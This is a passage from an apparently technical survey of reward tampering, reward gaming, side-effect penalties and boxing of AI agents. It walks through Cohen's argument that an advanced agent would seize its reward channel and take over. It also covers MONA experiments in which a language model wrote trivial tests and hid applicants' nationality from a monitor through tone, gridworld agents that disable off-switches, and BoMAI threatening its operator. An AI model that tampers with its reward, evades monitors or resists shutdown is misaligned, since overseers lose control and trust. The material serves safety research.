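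An agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no reason to defend itself against hackers or to preserve its reward function during an upgrade. Everitt and Hutter also found that it shares a weakness with utility indifference: it may build helpers that keep the old goal after the user has corrected the agent. They thought both kinds of agent would be useful. Designers who are confident in a reward function might want the agent to protect it, while those who expect to revise it need an agent that will let them.

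Direct learning can in principle distinguish a user from a hacker because the agent considers where the evidence came from, but only if the designers have correctly described how trustworthy each source is. If they haven't, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative, which is the objection Carey raised against CIRL. The counterfactual agent can distinguish a user from a hacker only if the hacker would not have attacked under the safe policy.

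In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed a combined design in which the agent learns its reward function by an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that someone will change the process itself. The agent can then anticipate ordinary corrections without resisting a more fundamental one. If the learning process goes wrong, the user can replace it with one that always returns the present reward function, which turns the agent into one that ignores changes. Armstrong and colleagues had warned that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. The combined design tries to avoid this problem by keeping such modifications out of the agent's plans, so that the agent gains nothing by causing them.

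The combination still leaves the user's access to the learning process unprotected, and a hacker could use that access to turn the agent into one that plans for changes. Everitt and Hutter noted in 2018 that an agent that ignores changes would not resist this conversion, but an agent that plans for them would resist being converted back.

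## False evidence and reward gaming

An agent that can't change its reward function may still be able to feed it false information, which is called input tampering. The function turns information about the world into a number, so an agent that controls the information can get a high number without doing its task. If the designers wrote a bad reward function, the agent can also get a high number from accurate information without doing what they intended, which is called reward gaming.

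### Telling tampering from gaming

Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with another version of their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it saw when it last looked at the goal area. Stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera lens. Another tile adds fake rocks. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent earns the most by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area.

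Let O_t be what the camera shows at time t, and let Φ_t be the relationship between the camera image and the features that matter for the task, here the positions of the rocks and diamonds. As before, S_t is the state, Θ_t is the implemented reward function and R_t is the reward. The agent's first action, A₁, can then affect its next reward in several ways:

| Behaviour | Path to the reward |
|---|---|
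| Pushing diamonds into the goal area, as intended | A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂ |
| Changing the reward function so that rocks count too | A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ |
| Taping fake diamonds to the lens | A₁ → Φ₂ → O₂ → R₂ |
| Pushing in rocks because the rule rewards them by mistake | A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂ |

Both kinds of tampering have their own paths in the diagram, which designers can look for and try to remove, but gaming uses the same path as the intended behaviour. If the designers accidentally swap the values of rocks and diamonds, no arrow in the diagram changes. The graphical criterion allows an instrumental control incentive on the state with or without the mistake, and designers can't remove that incentive because the agent would then have no reason to push anything.

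The line between input tampering and gaming also depends on what the analyst counts as part of the state. A camera with a picture taped to its lens still accurately shows what is in front of it. If the picture is part of the state, the fake diamonds affect the reward through S₂ rather than through a separate path. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by the relationship between the image and the task-relevant features. Some changes in that relationship are harmless, such as when the agent turns its head, so the designers also have to specify an intended range, which requires them to know part of what they want.

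Terminology also varies. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a special kind of gaming, and many researchers use "reward hacking" for any high score that the designers would not have wanted. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, separate interference with the measurement from other reward hacking because the remedies differ. Designers can fix a badly written reward by specifying it better, but to prevent tampering they need a system in which the agent can't control its own reward signal. Their examples of reward hacking include a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, this looks like input tampering, because the gripper changed how the image related to the grasp.

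### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau studied the extreme case, a "delusion box" that gives an agent control over everything it observes, including its reward. According to Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), they showed that reinforcement learning agents would choose to use the box. Hibbard compares the box to the rat experiments behind the term "wireheading".

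Africa and Ting prove a simple version of this result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, tampering always yields 1, and honest work yields at most 0.6 per step, then tampering now is worth at least 0.4 more than working now. This holds however heavily the agent discounts the future, even if it cares only about its next reward. The proof assumes that the agent can tamper in every state, so it doesn't cover cases where operators notice the tampering and stop it. In tests on small language models that graded their own summaries, the grades exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it.

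Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent may also lose something by deceiving itself. If the agent and the reward function use the same camera, an agent that covers the lens can no longer see where it is going, so it has some reason to keep its observations accurate. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can fool that camera and still see clearly through its own.

### Rewarding histories and beliefs

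A reward function based only on the latest image can't distinguish a real diamond from a fake one, but one based on everything the agent has seen and done may be able to. Everitt and colleagues show that such a history-based reward function can prevent input tampering whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history, so the function can withhold the reward as soon as the agent deviates from that policy. In the gridworld, the agent would earn its reward only by stepping up, stepping right and then stopping.

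Anyone who could write that reward function could more easily program the agent to take those steps. In practice, designers want a function that detects when the task is done and leaves the agent to find a good way to do it, and the proof does not provide one. A history-based function also stops working once the agent has replaced it, as a penalty for tampering does.

Everitt and colleagues also develop a proposal from Hibbard's work on model-based utility functions, in which the reward depends on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that plans ahead often keeps a belief state, a summary of its history that it uses to predict what it will see next. The designers apply the reward function to this summary instead of the camera image. In the gridworld, the agent's view is accurate at first and it can clear its lens later, so it predicts better if it keeps track of where the real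 diamonds are. If its beliefs distinguish real diamonds from pictures, taping a picture to the lens earns it no reward.

This creates a problem if the agent's predictive model changes. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9) because it lists the states in the opposite order. A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. As with changes to the reward function, an agent that takes model changes into account when planning may have a reason to preserve its present model, while an agent that ignores them doesn't. This last result holds only if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

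Belief-based rewards can prevent input tampering if two further conditions hold. The agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has made progress, because otherwise its beliefs need not track progress. The reward function must also interpret those beliefs correctly. If it treats a belief about rocks as a belief about diamonds, the agent can game the reward without input tampering, by collecting rocks while its camera is undamaged and its beliefs are accurate.

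### Would an advanced agent intervene?

These diagrams show that an agent might gain by tampering, but not that it would discover this or act on it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably do both, with catastrophic consequences. Cohen explains the argument's six premises in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

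The argument begins with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The number is always accurate, so the designers haven't specified a bad goal. But the agent's experience fits two explanations equally well: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can find out which is right by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, and from then on the agent will try to control what the camera reads.

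For this to happen, the agent must be able to think of possible sources of its reward at least as well as a person could. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess what earns points in each game and test those guesses. The strongest doubt is whether a trained agent pursues reward at all. Turner has argued that training uses reward to select behaviour, so the resulting agent need not pursue reward or even represent it. *Reward Function Design* makes the related point that an agent that judges complex plans with a learned estimate of future reward may misjudge any plan unlike those it tried in training. Cohen replies that an agent learning a new task must treat some observation as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls it reward. This reply is good for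 agents that keep learning new goals as they work, but weaker for a system that has finished training and receives no further evidence about its goal.

The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognising when information is worth acquiring. Cohen accepts that an advanced agent doesn't have to plan this way, because he has designed one that doesn't, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that do. He also describes a pessimistic agent that considers many plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. Some model will usually predict a bad result for a radically new plan, so the agent avoids such plans.

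Another premise is that the agent doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended. This fails most clearly in chess, where "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated game, so the agent might never consider the second explanation. Cohen thinks this protection disappears when an agent's work already requires it to understand cameras and computers. An interviewer suggested showing the agent examples of false readings and marking them as wrong. Cohen answered that the agent could conclude that its reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button that marks an error. He left open whether enough such complications could make the unwanted explanation too unlikely to consider.

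Testing the explanations must also be cheap. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it can tamper, and that tampering would raise its reward from 0.6 to 1 per step. Suppose a test would take one step and lose at most 0.6. With 1,000 steps left after the test, the expected gain is

0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4

which is well above 0.6. With only five steps left it is 0.02, and the test isn't worthwhile. This is why Cohen argues in a forum comment that an agent with a long horizon would probably try tampering just in case, even if it thought the intended explanation quite a bit more plausible. But the calculation leaves out the chance that somebody notices the test and turns the agent off, which could make even a brief experiment very expensive.

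The remaining premises explain why tampering would be catastrophic. Cohen and Hutter argue in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation) that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, leaving none for human survival. Their argument assumes that the agent could take some course of action that would let it take over the world. Nobody has shown that such a course exists, though large groups of people have tried to find one. An agent that can only make chess moves presumably has no such course available.

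Finally, Cohen assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat less capable opponents in any contest it could win. This is close to true by definition, but its opponents may not all be less capable. Other AI systems might be just as advanced and could guard against the agent. Cohen responds that the guards would also want to control their rewards, and that the agent could offer to secure theirs along with its own. This assumes that the guards satisfy the earlier premises too. Guards that care only about their next few rewards, for example, might have no reason to accept.

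### Approval one step at a time

When researchers notice reward hacking, they usually change the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) acknowledges that this typically works and that most known cases are benign, but argues that sufficiently capable systems pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes would tend to cause a catastrophe. Changing the reward also requires somebody to notice the problem, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for cases in which nobody does.

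MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses each action to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, so it can learn to take an early step that makes a later one easier to exploit. A MONA agent chooses its action a in state s to maximise only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still follow long plans, but only if the overseer expects each step to be useful.

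Farquhar and colleagues use an influence diagram to compare a MONA agent with an ordinary one. An ordinary agent's action can affect its utility through every later state and reward. A MONA agent's utility when it acts doesn't include later rewards, so the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on them. It still allows one on the overseer's approval, so the agent might try to make a bad action look good.

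They tested the method in three environments, giving the ordinary agent and the MONA agent the same rewards at each step. The only difference was whether rewards from later steps influenced what the agent learned to do in earlier ones.

In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its code did worse on good tests it had not written. The model was already too good at these problems, so Farquhar and colleagues had prompted it to start out as a bad programmer, which they think affected its learning in subtle ways.

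In another test, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made each decision from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with concern. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

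A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty probably didn't cause the ordinary agent to hide the information. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still used the hidden method. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The third environment was a gridworld in which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that blocked the camera with a box could push in both and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned further ahead were more likely to do this, and the MONA agent didn't. However, the approval it received came from a policy that already did the task properly. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to succeed, although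 some planning horizons still worked well without leading to tampering.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In a variation on the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the copy's result as the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the reward hacking returned.

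MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. Africa and Ting prove that an agent that cares only about its next reward will still tamper if a single action is enough. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, but a model might still pursue them for other reasons.

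The drawback of MONA is that the agent misses good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to get less measured reward than ordinary ones, almost by definition. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring.

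### Gaming when the goal is unspecified

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies for tampering don't show how to specify a good reward function. Incentive analysis can still reveal some forms of gaming if the designers can say which variables matter to them. The recommender's designers, for example, don't know how to score good recommendations, but they can check the diagram for an incentive to change users' opinions.

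The analysis can also show that an agent has no incentive to do what the designers want. Suppose the boat-racing game awards points only for hitting targets, and the diagram has separate nodes for hitting targets and finishing the race. No path leads from finishing the race to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on finishing the race. The designers could have discovered this before training, without fully defining good racing.

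Both findings depend on someone having included the right variable. Neither check would reveal that a reward function counts rocks when it should count diamonds, so someone still has to compare its numbers with what the users want. Direct learning and overseer approval are both meant to supply this information, but direct learning relies on a correct account of how people express their preferences, and approval relies on the overseer's judgement of each step.

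## Side effects

An agent can also cause harm by changing something that its reward leaves out. The instrumental control incentive doesn't cover this case, because the change has no effect on the agent's utility.

### Removing the reason to polarise

Carey and colleagues proposed redesigning the recommender that wins clicks by making its user's opinions more extreme. The designers can do little to stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can reward the system for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions instead of for actual clicks. In Carey's later version, the reward is the clicks the posts would get from the user if their opinions had developed while the system showed only inert content. In both versions, the opinions that the system influences no longer affect its utility, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

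In the numerical example, the user's original opinion is mild, so polarising posts score 5 and neutral posts score 4. The redesigned system therefore still shows polarising posts, and the user still ends up with an extreme opinion. The redesign removes from the score the 3 clicks that polarising posts gained by changing the user's opinion, but these posts still score higher because of the 1 extra click they gain without changing it.

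The redesign would work if polarising posts appealed less to a user with a mild opinion. Suppose they would get only 3 clicks from such a user instead of 5. They would still get 8 actual clicks, compared with 4 for neutral posts, so the original system would polarise the user. The redesigned system would compare 3 with 4 and choose neutral posts.

The predictions must also leave out the effect of changed opinions. Carey and colleagues suggested a model that treats posts as independent, or one that learns from users who have each seen a single post. Armstrong and Gorman argued in 2021 that such predictions can go wrong when the protected variable carries information about something else that affects the reward. They imagined a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who has an expensive mace. The player loses, rates the mace more highly than before and buys one. To remove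 the incentive to manipulate players, the designers reward the matching system for the purchases it predicts from the player's original rating.

But losing to a mace also teaches the player how to use one, so the rating and the skill change together in every match the system observes. The system therefore can't tell from this data whether a player with the skill but without the higher rating would buy the mace. If the rating causes the purchase in the system's model, the redesign works. A model in which the skill causes the purchase fits the data equally well, and a system with that model will keep choosing opponents with maces. If a few unusual players do gain the skill without changing their rating, the system may base its treatment of everyone on them.

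The researchers who defined the control incentive accepted that an agent with no such incentive over a variable may still influence it. They renamed the concept the "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. The new name clarifies the concept's scope, but a system in the game with no incentive to manipulate players' ratings may still behave as if it had one. Carey cites a partial remedy for recommenders from Carroll and colleagues (2022). Under certain assumptions, a system can infer a user's opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over a long series of interactions, and then estimate the hypothetical clicks.

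### The impact incentive

Carey defines the impact incentive, which includes by-products, by comparing what the agent does with a baseline. The analyst chooses a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c above 0. Let W(π) be the value that a variable W takes when the agent follows π. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W(π), W(π′))] > c

The two values of W share the same exogenous variables, so they differ only because of the policy. For the redesigned recommender, suppose the baseline is neutral posts and the distance between a mild and an extreme opinion is 1. The optimal policy shows polarising posts, so the expected distance is 1 and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1. If the baseline were polarising posts, the distance would be 0 and there would be no impact incentive, even though the user would end up with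 the same opinion.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on W if and only if W and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision, though not necessarily on the same path. If W is not downstream, no policy can change it. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact by definition. When both are downstream, copying the decision along the paths to W and to the utility gives a model with an impact incentive.

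If an agent can affect its utility at all, this criterion allows an impact incentive on everything else its decision might affect. In the redesigned recommender, it would flag the user's electricity bill as well as their opinions. The baseline and the distance, which do not appear in the diagram, therefore have to separate serious effects from trivial ones. The definition excludes side effects that only some optimal policies produce. If polarising and neutral posts both scored 4, there would be no impact incentive relative to neutral posts, but training could still produce a system that polarised its user.

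Whether an effect counts as a side effect can also depend on how the analyst models the agent. Carey gives an example, suggested by Paul Christiano, of a Q-learning system that takes one action, which affects the next state and through it the reward. There can be an instrumental control incentive on the next state if the analyst takes the system's utility to be the reward, but the effect on that state is only a side effect if the utility is taken to be the system's own estimate of the expected reward. The physical system is the same in both models, and it may steer the next state just as precisely.

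### Penalising changes to the world

An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world, which designers add to an agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward for taking action a in state s as

r(s, a) − β d(s_next; s′_next)

where s_next is the state that follows, s′_next is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the deviation between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The weight is what separates intended effects from side effects. An agent crossing a room can save a little time by walking into a vase, and a moderate penalty outweighs that gain. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

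Relative reachability measures deviation by how much harder it has become to reach other states. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, defined as the expected value of γ^N under the policy that maximises it. Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get to y, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 1, R is just the highest probability of ever getting there. For a set S of possible states, the deviation of the current state s from the baseline state s′ is

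d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

which is the average loss of reachability over all states y. Gains don't count.

An earlier approach penalised an agent only for making the baseline state unreachable. Under that rule, the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no further reason to avoid breaking others. Relative reachability distinguishes these cases, though not in proportion to the damage. Suppose a room contains three vases, each either intact or permanently broken, and γ is 1. Of the eight possible arrangements, breaking one vase puts four out of reach, for a deviation of 0.5, while breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a deviation of 0.875. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which might be learned from human feedback.

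The choice of baseline can give the agent new reasons to misbehave. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may try to stop the world from changing. Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't return to the starting state, so agents with a relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt.

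Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead the agent to reverse what it was rewarded for doing, which Krakovna and colleagues call "offsetting". In a different gridworld, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the end of the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent incurred a penalty for as long as the vase stayed safe. With discounted relative reachability, it rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

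The remedy is a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that step only. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing its work. The comparison must also include later effects, because putting a vase on a conveyor belt does no harm until the vase reaches the end. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the agent doing nothing from then on, both after the action and after waiting instead. With these changes, relative reachability avoided both interference and offsetting. A stepwise baseline still fails where doing nothing is itself destructive. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it.

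### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation measures side effects by changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, rather than by changes in which states it can reach. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) argues that an action that destroys options for many goals probably also destroys options for the goal the designers should have specified. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine because of a mistake in its reward, correcting the reward won't restore the machine.

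The designers supply some auxiliary reward functions. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect under the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The method uses

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where λ sets how cautious it is. For example, suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 6 and 4 after doing nothing and 3 and 5 after some action. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 10, so with λ at 0.5 the action costs the agent 0.2.

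The absolute value also penalises the agent for becoming better at the auxiliary goals. This helps discourage an agent that is about to be turned off from disabling its off-switch, which would improve its prospects for almost every goal. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also keep an agent from making improvements that people want.

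Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet that was already moving. They generated the auxiliary rewards at random, without describing any side effect. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five tests. Five auxiliary rewards were enough in the crate test. A version of relative reachability that used the never-acted baseline and penalised only losses failed the vase and off-switch tests. Turner and colleagues attributed the failures to those two design choices, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses.

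However, the simpler version of attainable utility preservation, which learned without a model and compared only one step, disabled the off-switch. To see why, suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty is only 1. If the comparison instead runs forward with the agent doing nothing, the agent stays on if it disabled the switch and shuts down if it waited, so the penalty is large. A higher λ also stopped the simpler agent from disabling the switch, but values above 1 kept it from finishing its tasks. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but incurred a penalty of λ, because it ended the episode and the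 agent could earn no more auxiliary reward.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the choice of λ. It replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, using conformal methods (statistical procedures for controlling error rates). The resulting guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes is useful when each harm is tolerable on its own, but a low rate could still include one disaster.

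### Impact measures in a twin graph

An impact measure compares what happens with what would have happened under a different policy, so an ordinary diagram of the agent's situation doesn't contain everything needed to compute it. Carey represents it in a twin graph, which places the actual and the hypothetical course of events side by side. For the recommender, the user's original opinions feed into both:

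original opinions, chosen posts → influenced opinions

original opinions, inert posts → counterfactual opinions

influenced opinions, counterfactual opinions → impact measure

The impact measure is part of the agent's utility, so a directed path now runs from the chosen posts through the influenced opinions to the utility. The diagram therefore allows an instrumental control incentive on opinions. Adding a penalty to the redesigned recommender restores the kind of incentive that the redesign removed, but the incentive is now to keep opinions close to the baseline.

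In practice, nobody can observe the counterfactual opinions, meaning what the same user would have thought after seeing other posts. Carey suggests instead comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Designers can estimate both distributions by experiment, but the comparison can miss changes in individual users. If half the users have mild opinions and half have extreme ones, a system that makes the mild users extreme and the extreme users mild has changed every user, yet the divergence is 0.

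### Delicate state and path-specific objectives

Penalties of this kind require a baseline that the designers are willing to defend, and they may not want to choose one for a person's political beliefs. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily cause harm through it. A state can be subtle because nobody can properly rank its values, but also for legal or practical reasons. For instance, a trading system's designers may know which share price they would like, but deliberately moving the price could be illegal.

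A path-specific objective rewards the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. Let Z be the delicate state, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. Up to a constant, the agent maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

This is the utility that would result if the agent took action a while the delicate state developed as it would have after ā. In the redesigned recommender, for example, Z is the user's opinion, ā is showing inert posts, and U is the predicted clicks. If the agent acts over many steps, the designers must also cut the indirect routes, where an action changes an ordinary part of the world that later changes the delicate part. Once they have, no directed path leads from the action to Z in the model the agent optimises, so the agent can have no instrumental control incentive on Z.

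To compute this objective, designers need a causal graph that separates the delicate state from everything else, and they must be able to observe the delicate state at least partly. They also need an estimate of Z(ā) that doesn't depend on the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to get one. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate state would develop if the agent followed a trusted policy. If that isn't possible, designers can use a rule for how the state naturally tends to change, or assume that it stays the same. Except for effects within a single time step, no experiment can identify the exact quantity without further assumptions, although designers can calculate it in a simulation.

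Some remedies for reward tampering work the same way, with the reward function as the delicate state. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function treats that function as fixed, while one that maximises a counterfactual reward function uses a trusted policy as its baseline. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all these methods need the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. It is hard to prove that a state is stable, though one bad case is enough to show that it is not.

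Their first experiment was a simple decision problem in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the short path whatever it does, so it takes the long one. If this agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, but the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

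The second experiment used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who got good recommendations visited more often, and all users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to earn their loyalty through good recommendations. All three ways of estimating how preferences would naturally develop reduced preference drift by similar amounts, with the trusted-policy version reducing it slightly more. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer.

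Preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An accurate system shows users more of what they already like, which in this simulation makes them like it more. The simulation's design therefore made preferences unstable, and removing the incentive could eliminate only part of the change.

### Removing a motive or penalising an effect

The difference between the two approaches is clear in the numerical recommender. Suppose the penalty is 5 for each unit of distance from a mild opinion:

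| Reward | Polarising posts | Neutral posts | Control incentive on opinion | Resulting opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 8 | 4 | Yes | Extreme |
| Clicks predicted from the original opinion | 5 | 4 | No | Extreme |
| Actual clicks minus the penalty | 3 | 4 | Yes | Mild |

In this example, only the penalty protects the user's opinion, by making the system's objective depend on that opinion. The designers may want this. Carey considers a platform where politically motivated creators are pushing users towards extremism. An impact penalty gives the recommender an incentive to suppress their posts, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no incentive to stop them, since it plans as if it has no influence over opinions.

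But the same penalty also gives the recommender an incentive to hide posts that would lead someone to a new interest or a well-founded change of mind. Carey therefore recommends an impact measure when designers have a clear idea of how a variable should behave, and a path-specific objective when they want to prevent deliberate manipulation but don't mind if the variable drifts for other reasons.

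## Boxing: reasons to leave and means of leaving

A recommender with a path-specific objective can change its user's opinions but has no incentive to. Boxing, by contrast, is usually meant to prevent an AI system from affecting the outside world even if it has an incentive to. Containment therefore depends on whether the agent can affect anything outside its box and whether it would gain by doing so.

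In an influence diagram, an instrumental control incentive on the outside world requires a path of this form:

action → outside world → utility

The arrow from the action to the outside world represents the agent's ability to affect it, and the arrow from the outside world to the utility represents a reason to do so. Removing either arrow removes the incentive. Removing the first also prevents side effects in the outside world, but if only the second is removed, the agent can still do damage there as a by-product.

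Incentive analysis addresses only the agent's reasons to leave the box. An analyst who believes that the box is sealed draws a diagram with no arrow from the agent's action to the outside world, and the diagram can't reveal a software fault that the analyst doesn't know about. *Containment Verification* (2026) addresses the agent's ability to leave, with a mathematical proof about the layer of software that passes an AI system's requests to the outside world. The proof treats the system as an empty placeholder, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the system's goals. It doesn't cover faults in the hardware, the operating system or the sandbox, which is the restricted environment where the system's code runs.

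### A door that ends the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that should have no reason to affect the world outside its box. "Myopic" means that it maximises only the rewards of its current episode, a period of work with a fixed number of steps.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave, but the remaining steps of the episode then run automatically, each with a reward of 0, before the door opens. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and begins it, and the door locks again.

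BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. Any effect on its rewards has to follow this path:

action in episode 1 → operator → outside world → room in episode 2 → rewards in episode 2

When BoMAI chooses an action in episode 1, it ignores the rewards in episode 2. The diagram therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on the outside world.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI earns 0.6 per step for honest work. After step 40, it finds a message that would persuade the operator to go outside and arrange for it to receive the maximum reward in every future episode. An agent whose objective included future episodes might send the message. But the operator's leaving would end the current episode, the only one BoMAI's objective covers, so BoMAI would lose 0.6 for each of the 60 remaining steps, a total of 36, and gain nothing. Waiting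 until the last step would avoid the loss but still bring no gain. MONA also removes later rewards from the agent's objective, but it optimises one step at a time, while BoMAI can plan freely within an episode.

The operator can still carry a harmful answer out of the room. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people could find the mistakes and try again. For example, they could ask BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. This is less reassuring if somebody acts on a bad answer before anyone finds the mistake. BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues reply that such a threat would hardly be credible, because BoMAI could carry it out only through the operator, who could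 do nothing.

### What BoMAI has to learn

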